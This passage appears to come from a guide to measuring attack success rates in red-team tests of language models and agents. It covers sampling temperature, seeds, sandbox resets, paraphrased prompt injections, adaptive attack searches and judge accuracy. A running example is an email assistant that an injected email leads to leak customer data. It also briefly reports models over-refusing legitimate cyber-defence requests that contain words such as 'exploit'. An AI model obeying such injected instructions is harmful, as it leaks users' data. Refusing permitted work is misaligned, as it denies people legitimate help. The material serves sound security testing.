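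| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

About half of the average increase in flip rate came between temperatures of 0 and 0.3, so even a low temperature is quite different from 0. The flip rate also depends on the number of runs, much as an any-of-k rate depends on k, so a flip rate from five runs isn't comparable with one from 40.

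Some of the flips came from the judge, a Claude 3.5 Haiku model run at its default temperature of 1. Larsen looked at requests whose five greedy responses were identical, so any difference in verdict had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed verdicts for 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. The number could be much higher, because this check can't detect the judge's inconsistency where the responses differed. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it alone would have produced mixed verdicts for about 51 of the 876.

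The judge's noise is a less convincing explanation for the increase with temperature, because the judge's settings stayed the same throughout. It could still contribute if models write more ambiguous responses at higher temperatures. Larsen couldn't run the check for the other two models, so the 7.8% is best treated as an upper limit on how often the models themselves changed their behaviour in five greedy runs.

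### An unchanged average can hide a wider spread

Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 under 49 combinations of decoding settings, with temperatures up to 2.0, and collected 49 responses per request under each combination. The average one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance that at least one of the 49 responses succeeded rose with temperature, top-k and top-p.

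The difference arose because, as the temperature rose, many requests that had often succeeded did so less often, while others went from a practically zero chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average but not over 49 attempts, because a rise from 0% to 5% matters far more to a persistent attacker than a fall from 100% to 80%.

A hypothetical example with ten goals shows how this fits with Larsen's finding. At a low temperature, attacks always succeed on two goals and never on the other eight. At a higher temperature, they succeed 80% of the time on the first two and 5% of the time on the rest.

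| Measure | Low temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Average one-attempt rate | 20% | 20% |
| Goals with mixed results in five attempts | 0% | 32% |
| Any-of-49 rate | 20% | 94% |

A flip rate measures how often results vary, and an average success rate measures how often attacks succeed, so one can rise while the other stays the same. Larsen's data partly fit this pattern, since verdicts were least stable at temperature 1, yet the share of responses that fully complied was lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the models may have written less coherent answers at that temperature.

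Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 20% and the sizes of the changes don't apply to current products. The mechanism probably still applies, since it follows from the temperature formula. It also complicates Larsen's advice to run safety-critical systems at low temperatures. A low temperature makes behaviour more consistent, which helps against an attacker who repeats one weak wording, but it also makes any successful wording work more reliably.

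### Measuring at the deployed settings

Temperature can raise or lower an attack's success probability, so the assessor should measure the success rate with the settings that real users get. These include the temperature, top-k, top-p, the limit on output length and any setting for how long the model reasons. If the assessor can't find out which settings the company uses, testing through the product is better than guessing the values and calling the model directly.

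Temperature 0 is still useful for diagnosing why results vary. Suppose the email assistant leaks in 6 of 40 attempts at the deployed temperature. The assessor reruns the same wording ten times at temperature 0 and compares the outputs. If they are identical, random sampling probably explains most of the original variation. If they differ early, something else may be changing between attempts, such as a date in the system prompt, a search result or a file from an earlier attempt. Finding the first token where two outputs differ, as Thinking Machines Lab did, often helps locate the cause.

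The success rate in those ten greedy runs shouldn't replace the 15% unless the company runs the assistant at temperature 0. At that setting, 40 attempts with one wording will be nearly identical and will mostly produce either no leaks or 40, so the assessor learns more from changing the wording or the surrounding emails than from further repetition.

Larsen's rule for choosing the number of runs works poorly for security tests. For Llama, a single greedy response had a 98.7% chance of matching the majority verdict of the five greedy responses, so Larsen considers one run enough at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the chance was 90.3%. Matching the majority is a reasonable aim for someone who wants to know a model's typical behaviour, but for an attack that succeeds 15% of the time, the majority verdict is "failed", and a single attempt matches it 85% of the time by missing the vulnerability.

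An assessor who runs an open-weight model can remove most of the arithmetic variation by fixing the GPU type, the number of GPUs, the batch size and the software version. Calculating in FP32 also removes most of it. Yuan and colleagues provide a tool, LayerCast, that calculates in FP32 but stores the model in 16 bits to save memory. These measures are good for reproducing a particular leak, but they are less suitable for measuring how often leaks occur if the deployed system runs in BF16 on busy servers, because they remove variation that users experience.

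### Using and recording seeds

Fixing the seed makes the random number generator repeat the same sequence of numbers. It doesn't fix the token probabilities, so a rounding difference in them can still change which token is drawn. Yuan and colleagues warn that fixed seeds don't always give repeatable output, even when combined with the deterministic modes of common machine-learning software.

Each attempt needs its own seed. If the assessor runs a model locally and uses seed 42 for all 40 attempts, they may be near-copies of one another, and the number of leaks would then be close to 0 or 40 whatever the true rate is. The assessor should also choose the seeds before the test, for example 1 to 40, and report the results for all of them, not only those that produced a leak.

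The log should record the seed of every attempt and the conditions that affect what the seed reproduces. Larsen's paper is a good model. It lists the software versions, GPU type, batch size, temperatures, seeds, top-k, top-p and maximum output length, and states that no special settings for determinism were active. The assessor should still save the complete output and every tool command, because rerunning with the same seed may not reproduce them.

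### When a provider offers no temperature or seed

Hosted models don't all offer the same controls, and a new version may not accept a setting that the old one did. The assessor should check the provider's documentation for the exact snapshot (a model version with a fixed name or date) shortly before the test and keep a copy of the relevant page. If the service ignores an unsupported setting instead of returning an error, the log will contain a temperature that had no effect. If a setting is left out, the provider's default applies. Larsen set no temperature for the Claude judge, so it ran at the default of 1.

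A short test can show whether a temperature setting works. The assessor chooses a harmless request that invites a long answer, sends it 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at the default, and compares how soon the answers diverge. If the setting works, the answers at 0 should usually share a much longer opening than those at the default, though they may still differ, as the 80 distinct answers about Feynman show. To test a seed the same way, the assessor uses a single seed for one group of requests and a different seed for each request in the other.

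If the service doesn't let the assessor set the temperature, the assessor measures at the provider's fixed setting, which is also what users get, and reports it as "provider default, not adjustable". The assessor then can't run the greedy control, but this doesn't harm the estimate of the success rate. Without a seed, the assessor can't replay a particular leak, so the only evidence that it happened is the attempt's record and the sandbox's logs. Each record therefore needs the time, the full output, and the request identifier if the provider supplies one.

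Server load affects the arithmetic, and a provider can change the model without notice, so it is better to spread the attempts over several sessions than to run them all in one. When comparing two versions of the email assistant, the assessor should alternate between them. Testing one version on a quiet Sunday and the other on a busy Monday would mix any difference between the versions with any difference between the days.

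### Resetting the target between attempts

An agent changes its environment as it works. After a successful attack, the email assistant's sent folder contains a message to the outside address, and its memory, if it has one, may contain a note that such messages are acceptable, which might make the next attempt more likely to succeed. After a failed attack, the assistant might have saved a warning about the sender, which would make the next attempt harder. Starting a new chat session doesn't clear the sent folder or the memory.

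In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) kept changes made in one run from carrying over to the next by building a new environment for each one. They tested agents on a small isolated network of containers, which are self-contained software environments that a script can create and delete. They ran each of 24 combinations of goal, model and attack text 50 times, for 1,200 runs in total. One goal was to get altered code into a shared repository. Without a reset, the altered code from one success would still have been there in the next run, and a reviewer could easily have counted it twice.

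For the email assistant, the assessor would save the state of the sandbox once, before the first attempt, and restore it before each later attempt. The saved state should include the mailbox, files, memory, calendar, account permissions and any counters that a filter uses to block suspicious senders. After each restore, the malicious email should be in the inbox and unread. To confirm that the reset works, the assessor can leave a harmless marker in each of these places and check that the next restore removes it.

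The order of the results is a further check on whether the attempts are independent. If they are, six successes should be scattered through the 40 attempts. The chance that all six would fall within the first ten is about 1 in 18,000, so that pattern would strongly suggest that something changed after the tenth attempt. Perhaps a filter had begun to detect the email.

Resetting everything measures the risk from an attack on an assistant in a clean state. A company may also want to know whether a series of emails can gradually corrupt the assistant's memory. To test this, the assessor keeps the memory within each series, resets it only between series, and counts each series as one trial.

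### Repeating an adaptive search

Generating the attack with software adds another source of randomness. An adaptive search usually relies on a language model to propose new wordings, and that model also samples its tokens. Two searches with the same goal and target can therefore end with different wordings, one that works and one that fails.

*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation. It compared a new search method with an existing type of adaptive search on agents that handle email, code repositories and chat messages. Each search could run the target up to 129 times and stopped at the first success. The success rate is the share of 81 pairs, each combining a user task with an attack goal, for which the search succeeded. On four of its seven models, the study repeated the whole set of searches with three seeds.

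| Target model | Existing search, mean ± standard deviation | New search, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 8.2 ± 1.9% | 68.3 ± 3.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33.3 ± 3.3% | 90.5 ± 1.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.8 ± 3.8% | 65.8 ± 0.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 30.0 ± 5.8% | 73.7 ± 2.6% |

On these four models, the smallest gap between the two methods is 23 points, far larger than the variation between repeated searches, so the new method's advantage is clearly not due to chance in a single run. GPT-4.1 was one of the models without repeated searches. The new method scored 58.0% on it and the existing one 56.8%, a difference of one pair out of 81, which a second run could easily have reversed.

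Three repetitions are enough to support a gap of 23 points but give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs. If the rates are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the one calculated from three values, so the 0.7 points for GPT-5.1 could reflect a true standard deviation above 4 points. All three runs also used the same 81 pairs, and Lee and colleagues note that the results describe variation between searches, not how the attack would perform on new tasks.

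An assessor who uses an automated search on the email assistant should repeat the search from the beginning, with a new seed each time. Rerunning the best wording from a single search measures how reliable that wording is, but not how likely another search would be to find one as good. Both can matter to the company, so the log should record which search produced each wording to keep the two measurements separate.

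### Stable totals and unstable cases

Repeating a large test in full is expensive, but researchers can repeat a representative part of it. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*, built 155 test cases in which misleading files are meant to steer an agent into unsafe actions during an ordinary task. In a separate study, they ran 60 of the cases repeatedly to check how much random agent behaviour affected their results, choosing cases that covered the different kinds of risk. Attack success is determined by a fixed rule for each case, which checks the files and records the agent leaves behind, so changes between runs can't come from a judge model's random sampling, as Larsen's flips could.

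The overall success rate usually varies much less between runs than the results of individual cases do. Suppose that 20 of 60 attacks always succeed, 20 never do and 20 succeed half the time. The overall rate will average 50%, with a standard deviation of only 3.7 points between runs, but the results of about ten cases will differ between any two runs. A single run would therefore give a fair summary of this agent's overall vulnerability, but a developer who used it as a list of attacks to fix would miss about ten that work half the time.

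## Testing several wordings of the same attack

The 15% success rate measured for the email assistant applies to a single text. Another 400 attempts with that text would estimate its rate more precisely, but they wouldn't show how often the attack succeeds when the attacker phrases the instruction as a polite request, buries it in a quoted reply or writes it in German. The company presumably cares about the weakness itself, that instructions in incoming mail can cause a leak, and an attacker can exploit it with any wording. A claim about the weakness therefore requires testing a sample of wordings.

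In experimental psychology, the "fixed-effect fallacy" means treating the few stimuli in an experiment as if no others existed. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the term to studies that take one output as typical of a prompt. A study makes the same mistake with prompts if it takes one wording as typical of an attack.

### How much rewording changes the result

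Wording can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attacks that plant entries in an AI agent's long-term memory, using five wordings in each of four surrounding structures, with 30 samples per combination on each of three models. On GPT-5.4, an explicit request to save something succeeded 97.5% of the time, while a passing note succeeded 2.5% of the time. The surrounding structure made little difference. An assessor who tested only one of these wordings could have reported that the agent was defenceless or nearly immune, depending on which one they used.

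Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, studied milder changes on a larger scale. They took 370 harmful requests from two public test sets and used five versions of each: the original English, a paraphrase made by translating the request into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They sent all 1,850 texts to five models at temperature 0.

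| Share of requests with an unsafe answer | Original form | Worst single form | Any of the five forms | Safe in the original, unsafe in another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

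No wording was the most dangerous on every model. Only six of the 20 comparisons between a reworded version and the original showed a statistically significant difference, and in most of those the rewording reduced unsafe answers. Different requests failed in different wordings, so an assessor who tests only the strongest wording will miss some failures. On average, testing one wording identified 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five, and testing three identified 85%. These percentages would be lower if measured against a larger set of wordings.

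Testing five forms of an attack also means making five attempts, so Zhou and colleagues checked whether repetition alone could explain the extra failures. They sent the original text five times to two of the models at temperature 0 and found no new unsafe answers in 370 requests. Larsen's greedy runs were less stable, but they used smaller models, a three-way verdict and a judge that sampled at temperature 1. At a normal deployment temperature, repetition would presumably uncover some failures too.

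In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) made 25 variants of each of about 65 requests for malicious material that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused. GPT-4o gave at least partial help on only 4.4% of the variants, but at least one variant succeeded for 27.7% of the requests. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 5.3% and 31.8%. If every variant had been equally likely to succeed, about 67% and 74% of the requests would have succeeded at least once, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of requests. The content of a request mattered more than its wording. Variants asking for ransomware text got help 16% of the time from one model and 24% from the other, while those asking for malware code never did. Heverin ran each variant once, so the data can't separate the effect of rewording from random sampling.

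Rewording an attack doesn't always change whether it works. *GitInject* (2026) tested ten paraphrases of each of two hidden-instruction attacks against an AI agent that processes proposed code changes. All the paraphrases worked when placed in a configuration file, and none worked when placed in the description of the code change. The test was small, with one model and one run per paraphrase, but it suggests that an assessor who varied only the wording would have missed that the outcome depended on where the text was placed.

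### Context and conversation history

Placement affected other kinds of target as well. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) hid instructions in scientific papers that a model was asked to review. Wording had the largest effect on Gemini 3 Flash, but an instruction at the bottom of the document also worked much better than one at the top or in the middle. Repeating the instruction didn't help consistently.

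The legitimate user's request can also change the result. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), requests that told the agent where to look on a networking site raised the success rate of injections in the profile's "About" section from 52% to 59%, while injections in other sections generally succeeded slightly less often. An attacker can't control this request, so the assessor should base it on what real users ask.

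An agent also builds up a history as it works. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) isolates this factor by keeping the same 20 scenarios and changing which tool result in the sequence contains the injection. For the email assistant, the assessor could place the malicious email first in one set of attempts and after nine harmless ones in another. The assessor can also save an earlier conversation with the employee as a fixed script and load it at the start of each fresh session, which varies the history without letting one attempt affect the next.

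The number of attempts needed to test every combination grows quickly. Ten wordings, four positions in the mailbox, three user requests and two histories make 240 combinations. To estimate an average over all of them, the assessor can draw combinations at random and record which one each attempt used. To find out whether position matters, the assessor should instead try the same wordings in each position.

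### Defining the family before testing

A family of wordings is the set of texts that the success rate is meant to cover. Before seeing any results, the assessor should define in writing what stays fixed across the family and what may vary. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method, since otherwise they may not measure the same thing. In the email example, every variant would ask for the same data to go to the same outside address, and the same sandbox check would decide success. Tone, length, language and formatting could vary.

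Rewording an attack easily changes its goal by accident. For its closest level of paraphrase, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) requires the new text to contain exactly the same entities, events and actions as the old one. Looser levels may drop some of them. Zhou and colleagues used a model to check whether reworded requests kept their harmful intent. In three of the forms, 92% to 94% of the texts did, but only 82% of the indirect questions did, and some of these questions had become abstract and harmless. Leaving out the texts that had lost their harmful intent barely changed the overall result. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests that failed in any form fell from 27.8% to 25.9%.

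Heverin's variants are harder to defend as wordings of the same attack. Some asked for a high-level or non-operational description of the forbidden material, which is arguably a milder goal than the original request, and a partial answer counted as a failure of the model. Some of the measured instability may therefore come from the model responding reasonably to milder requests.

A safety-trained model asked to rewrite an attack may refuse or quietly soften it. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by using translation software for three of their four rewritten forms, and they sent every target the same prepared texts. However, those three forms probably resemble each other more than texts by different attackers would, because the same software produced them. The target could also look safer than it is if every wording of an attack contains the same alarming word. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026)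 examined 2,390 conversations from a cyber defence competition and found that models refused 30.5% of legitimate requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of comparable requests without them.

Assessors have to exclude some variants, but the reason must not depend on whether the variants worked. Suppose the assessor writes 60 wordings for the email assistant, removes six that changed the goal and four near-duplicates, and tests the other 50. The log should contain all 60, with the reason for each exclusion. If half of the 50 never cause a leak and the assessor afterwards discards them as badly written, the average success rate doubles. Zhou and colleagues flagged texts that failed their quality checks for manual review instead of silently replacing them. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) isn't a security study, but its reporting is a good model.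 It registered the paraphrase tests in advance and reported both the valid runs (2,105) and the attempted runs (2,106).

### Dividing attempts between wordings and repeats

Suppose the assessor can make 200 attempts. They could try ten wordings 20 times each or fifty wordings four times each. The second plan nearly always gives a better estimate of the family's average success rate, because attempts with the same wording tend to have the same result, so repeating a wording usually adds less information than trying a new one.

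The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, measures how strong this tendency is. It is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between clusters, here between wordings. If p is the average success rate over the family, then:

ρ = (variance of the wordings' true success rates) / (p × (1 - p))

When every wording has the same success rate, ρ is 0, and when each wording either always works or never does, ρ is 1. Between these extremes, ρ depends on how much the success rates vary. If half the wordings in a family succeed 5% of the time and the other half 25%, the average is 15% and ρ is about 0.08. If a quarter succeed 60% of the time and the rest never do, the average is again 15%, but ρ is about 0.53.

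The design effect converts this correlation into a loss of information. With m attempts per wording, each attempt is correlated with m - 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the measured average by:

design effect = 1 + (m - 1)ρ

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it in 1965 for surveys that interview several people in each neighbourhood. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. With ρ = 0.3, ten wordings tried 20 times each have a design effect of 6.7, so the 200 attempts have an effective sample size of about 30. Fifty wordings tried four times each also make 200 attempts, but the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size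 is about 105.

| Effective sample size of 200 attempts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 200 attempts | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 wordings, 20 attempts each | 69 | 30 | 14 |
| 50 wordings, 4 attempts each | 154 | 105 | 65 |
| 200 wordings, 1 attempt each | 200 | 200 | 200 |

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that when a model rates one item repeatedly, the effective number of ratings can never exceed 1/ρ. The same limit applies to repeated attempts with one wording. If ρ is 0.3, even a million attempts with the original email provide no more information about the family than 3.3 independent attempts would.

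Few attack studies publish ρ, but research on other uses of language models gives an idea of its size. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a ρ of 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 to 407. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found values from 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark. The success rates in *Hidden in Memory* allow a rough estimate for attacks. Across its five wordings, ρ is about 0.7 for GPT-5.4 but only about 0.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where the rates ranged from 0% to 24%. Five deliberately contrasting wordings are too few for a more precise estimate. Results for the same wordings can evidently be strongly clustered on one target and weakly on another, so the assessor should estimate ρ from a pilot on the actual target.

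Different wordings of an attack can form clusters. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that the prompts in test sets often come from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between results from the same template, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts. Fifty wordings that a model generated from two examples therefore shouldn't count as fifty independent ones.

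Kaur also gives an example of a report that omits the figures readers need to make this correction. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The model had answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 answers, but the card didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience. Kaur recommends publishing the number of answers per prompt, ρ and the effective sample size. The effective sample size is mainly useful for planning, because the confidence interval should come from a method that handles clusters directly, such as resampling whole wordings.

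### When more repeats are worth having

Repeats are the right choice when the claim is about one text. If the company has patched the assistant against a particular email, the assessor needs many attempts with that email to see whether its success rate has fallen. Repeats are also right for the case of an attacker who has found a working text and needs it to work every time.

Repeated attempts also help measure how success rates vary within the family, which is why Freenor and colleagues repeated each attack 50 times. A separate calculation set the number of attacks at 384, which keeps the average's margin of error to at most five percentage points with one try per attack. The assessor can estimate ρ only after trying at least some wordings more than once.

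Cost can also favour repetition. Writing a new wording and checking that it preserves the goal may take a person several minutes, while another attempt costs only computing time. For a fixed budget, a standard result from survey sampling gives the most efficient number of attempts per wording:

m = √((cost of a new wording / cost of an attempt) × (1 - ρ)/ρ)

If a new wording costs ten times as much as an attempt, this gives about five attempts per wording when ρ is 0.3 and nine or ten when ρ is 0.1. When a model can write and check new wordings almost for free, the best number of attempts per wording is close to one.

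### Fixed and adapted attacks in BrowseSafe++

A set of wordings prepared in advance leaves out attackers who rewrite a failed attack after seeing what happened. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this rewriting makes for agents that browse the web. Most of their injections came from real websites and were collected between September 2025 and September 2026, so they are a sample of what attackers actually write. On each of 1,024 tasks, they first tried the original injection once. If it failed, a set of models used feedback from the failed attempt to revise its wording, formatting or placement and tried again, repeating this until the attack succeeded or had used 64 attempts. They restored the sandbox before every attempt.

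The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the target, and the adapted ones on 30.66% to 95.41%. The original injections had one attempt per task, while the adapted ones had up to 64, and no group of tests repeated the original text 64 times. If attempts are independent, however, the success rate from repeating the original text 64 times can't exceed 1 − (1 − p)^64, where p is the average one-attempt success rate.

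| Target | Original injection, one attempt | Highest possible rate from repeating it 64 times | Adapted, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73.4% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27.0% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31.5% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85.1% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 92.7% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85.1% | 95.02% |
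| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31.5% | 95.41% |

For GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, extra attempts alone can't plausibly explain the increase. The limit for GPT-5.5 is based on only five successes, but even if its true one-attempt rate were twice as high, repetition could reach at most 47%. For the other four targets, the limit after 64 attempts is too high to rule out this explanation. The result after eight attempts is more informative for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Chen and colleagues report that the adaptive search had succeeded on 78.91% of tasks by then, when repetition could have reached at most 28%. Repetition probably achieves much less than these limits, because the limits assume that every task is equally easy to attack.

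The gain that remains after subtracting the effect of repetition may come from variety as well as feedback, because some of the new texts the search tried might have worked without feedback. Separating the two effects would take three groups of tests with 64 attempts per task. One would repeat the original text, another would use 63 rewrites prepared in advance, and the third would run the adaptive search. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of variety, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of feedback. An assessor could run a smaller version for the email assistant, with perhaps ten attempts per group on each of several goals.

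Testing with fixed texts can also make a defence look more effective than it is. A detector that Chen and colleagues trained on their data blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections and cut the one-attempt success rate on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite by about two thirds, from 4.00% to 1.37%. Against the adaptive search, it cut the rate only from 93.55% to 84.18%.

### Why the best wording looks better than it is

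The measured success rate of the best-performing wording in a family is biased upwards, because a wording can come out best partly by luck. Wu and Lim avoided this bias with their fresh calls. Its size depends on how the assessor divides the attempts among wordings. Suppose ten wordings for the email assistant all have a true success rate of 15% and the assessor tries each 20 times. The best of them will show a rate of 28% on average. If the assessor instead tries fifty such wordings four times each, the best will show 62% on average. Spreading attempts over many wordings gives a better estimate of the family's average but a much worse estimate of its best member.

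Fresh attempts also fix this problem. The assessor might try 50 wordings four times each, take the one with the most leaks, and run it another 40 times in fresh sessions. Only those 40 attempts count towards its published rate. If 7 of them cause a leak, the estimate is 17.5%, even if three of the first four did. Including the first four would bring back some of the bias.

The same problem arises when the assessor selects an attack generator rather than a text. Freenor and colleagues produced ten revised versions of their generator and kept the one with the highest measured average. They did this for both methods they compared, so neither had an obvious advantage, but unless they measured the selected versions again, both averages are probably somewhat too high.

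Retesting the chosen wording with fresh attempts corrects its measured success rate, but doesn't make that rate representative of the family. A report should therefore also give the family's average rate and the number of wordings tried, because a leak rate of 17.5% means something different for the first email an attacker thought of than for the best of fifty.

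## Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

Every measured success rate depends on the judge, which is the person or program that decides whether each attempt succeeded. For the email assistant, the judge could be a script that reads the sandbox's mail log, a rule that searches the assistant's reply for certain words, a trained classifier, a general-purpose language model or a person. Any of them can report a success that didn't happen (a false positive) or miss one that did (a false negative). A judge's true-positive rate is the share of real successes that it reports as successes, and its false-positive rate is the share of real failures that it reports as successes. Running more attempts changes neither rate, so it makes the measured success rate more precise but doesn't correct any bias caused by the judge's errors.

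### Defining success

A verdict can only be right or wrong against a written criterion. "The assistant leaks data" is too vague to settle several cases. The assistant might write the message but leave it in the drafts folder, send it without the attachment, or send one customer's name instead of the whole list. It might also send everything, but the company's mail gateway blocks the message. The assessor should decide before the test which of these outcomes count as success. Recording the outcomes as separate stages is better still, because the company can then see how often the model followed the attacker's instructions and how often another control prevented the damage.

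Researchers often don't define harm themselves. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences and digital libraries, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left it to the model acting as judge, and 23 gave none (some papers fell into more than one group). In most of these papers, then, an inherited classifier, prompt or word list determined what the success rate measured. The review covers academic papers up to June 2025 that describe their work as red teaming, so its figures may not hold for commercial security tests.

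Two reasonable criteria can lead to opposite verdicts on the same response. One model, asked for fake news, wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged the story for violence, while two other judges treated it as parody. When Wan and colleagues labelled responses themselves, they required a plausible harmful consequence to count an attack like this one as successful. For weapons and hacking requests, they counted any response that supplied steps, even if the steps wouldn't work.

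The cutoff on a numerical score is part of the success criterion too. When a judge scored harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only the top score gave 1.3%.

### Checking the state of the system

A state check tests what the assistant did rather than what it said. The assessor plants an invented customer record containing a unique code in the mailbox. After each attempt, a script searches the outgoing mail log for a message to the attacker that contains the code. If the assistant sends the data and then tells the employee that it ignored a suspicious instruction, the script reports a success. If the assistant claims to have sent the data but never used the mail tool, the script reports a failure. A judge that read only the final reply would probably misclassify both attempts.

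This check removes most of the doubt when the harm is an event that the sandbox records and the records cover every route by which it could happen. The remaining mistakes come from gaps in the check. It could miss a successful attack if the assistant puts the code in a calendar invitation or a web address it opens, or translates or encodes the record so that a search for the exact code fails. A message left over from an earlier attempt or an employee's legitimate request to send the same record would produce a false positive.

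The assessor can look for such gaps before the attack begins by manually sending the code through each available route and checking whether the script detects it. Running a few dozen ordinary sessions without the malicious email then shows whether the script raises false alarms. A script that passes both tests still has unknown gaps, but far fewer than a judge that evaluates text.

State checks don't help when the harm is in what the assistant writes. If the attacker wants the assistant to give the employee a misleading summary, the sandbox can show that the assistant wrote a reply but not whether the reply was misleading. The assessor then needs one of the other judges.

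### What judges of text miss

Keyword rules usually look for refusal phrases and count every response without one as a success, including nonsense and off-topic answers. They can also count real successes as refusals. The widely used list that Wan and colleagues tested includes "never", "cannot" and "is not", which can easily appear in a fully compliant answer. Rules are much better at finding an exact string, such as a planted code.

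A classifier, a model trained to sort text into fixed categories, tends to miss harms outside those categories. OpenAI's Moderation service has no category for misinformation, and misinformation requests accounted for 23 of the 35 successes it missed in the same study. The service also scores the response without the request. On one target it raised 34 false alarms, 32 of them apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

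A general-purpose language model can read the request, the response and a written criterion together. Its verdict depends on the criterion's wording, and style can mislead the model. People handle unusual cases best, but they are slow and limited by what they know. The person who labelled responses for Wan and colleagues could tell whether code would work but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

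The study measured these differences by giving eight judges the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The attack added an optimised string of characters to each request sent to the models. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and found 48 successes (4.6%).

| Judge | Real successes reported (of 48) | Failures reported as successes (of 992) | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
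| Keyword rule | 41 (85%) | 27 (2.7%) | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 classifier | 45 (94%) | 20 (2.0%) | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 (56%) | 6 (0.6%) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 (27%) | 45 (4.5%) | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, score from 1 to 5, no criteria | 32 (67%) | 16 (1.6%) | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 38 (79%) | 12 (1.2%) | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o, scores from 0 to 10, with criteria | 41 (85%) | 24 (2.4%) | 6.3% |
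| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 39 (81%) | 8 (0.8%) | 4.5% |

The GPT-4o judge with a five-point scale counted exactly the right number of successes, but it missed a third of the real ones and counted an equal number of failures as successes. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual verdicts are correct. Overall accuracy is also uninformative when successes are rare, since a judge that labeled every response a failure would have been right 95% of the time. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses, and 39 of the 48 real successes were among the 112 on which they disagreed. One person assigned the reference labels, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be differences of opinion.

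*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) looked only at difficult cases. People labelled 6,642 responses, from five attack methods and four models, that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, 5,205 of these (78%) were harmless, although the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. Four other judges did little better on average than a coin toss at separating the harmful responses from the harmless ones. The selection left out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right, so this result doesn't mean that judges are right only half the time across a whole test. It is also impossible to calculate how many successes the first judge missed, because the sample included only responses it had flagged.

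### Changing only the judge in the Garak scanner

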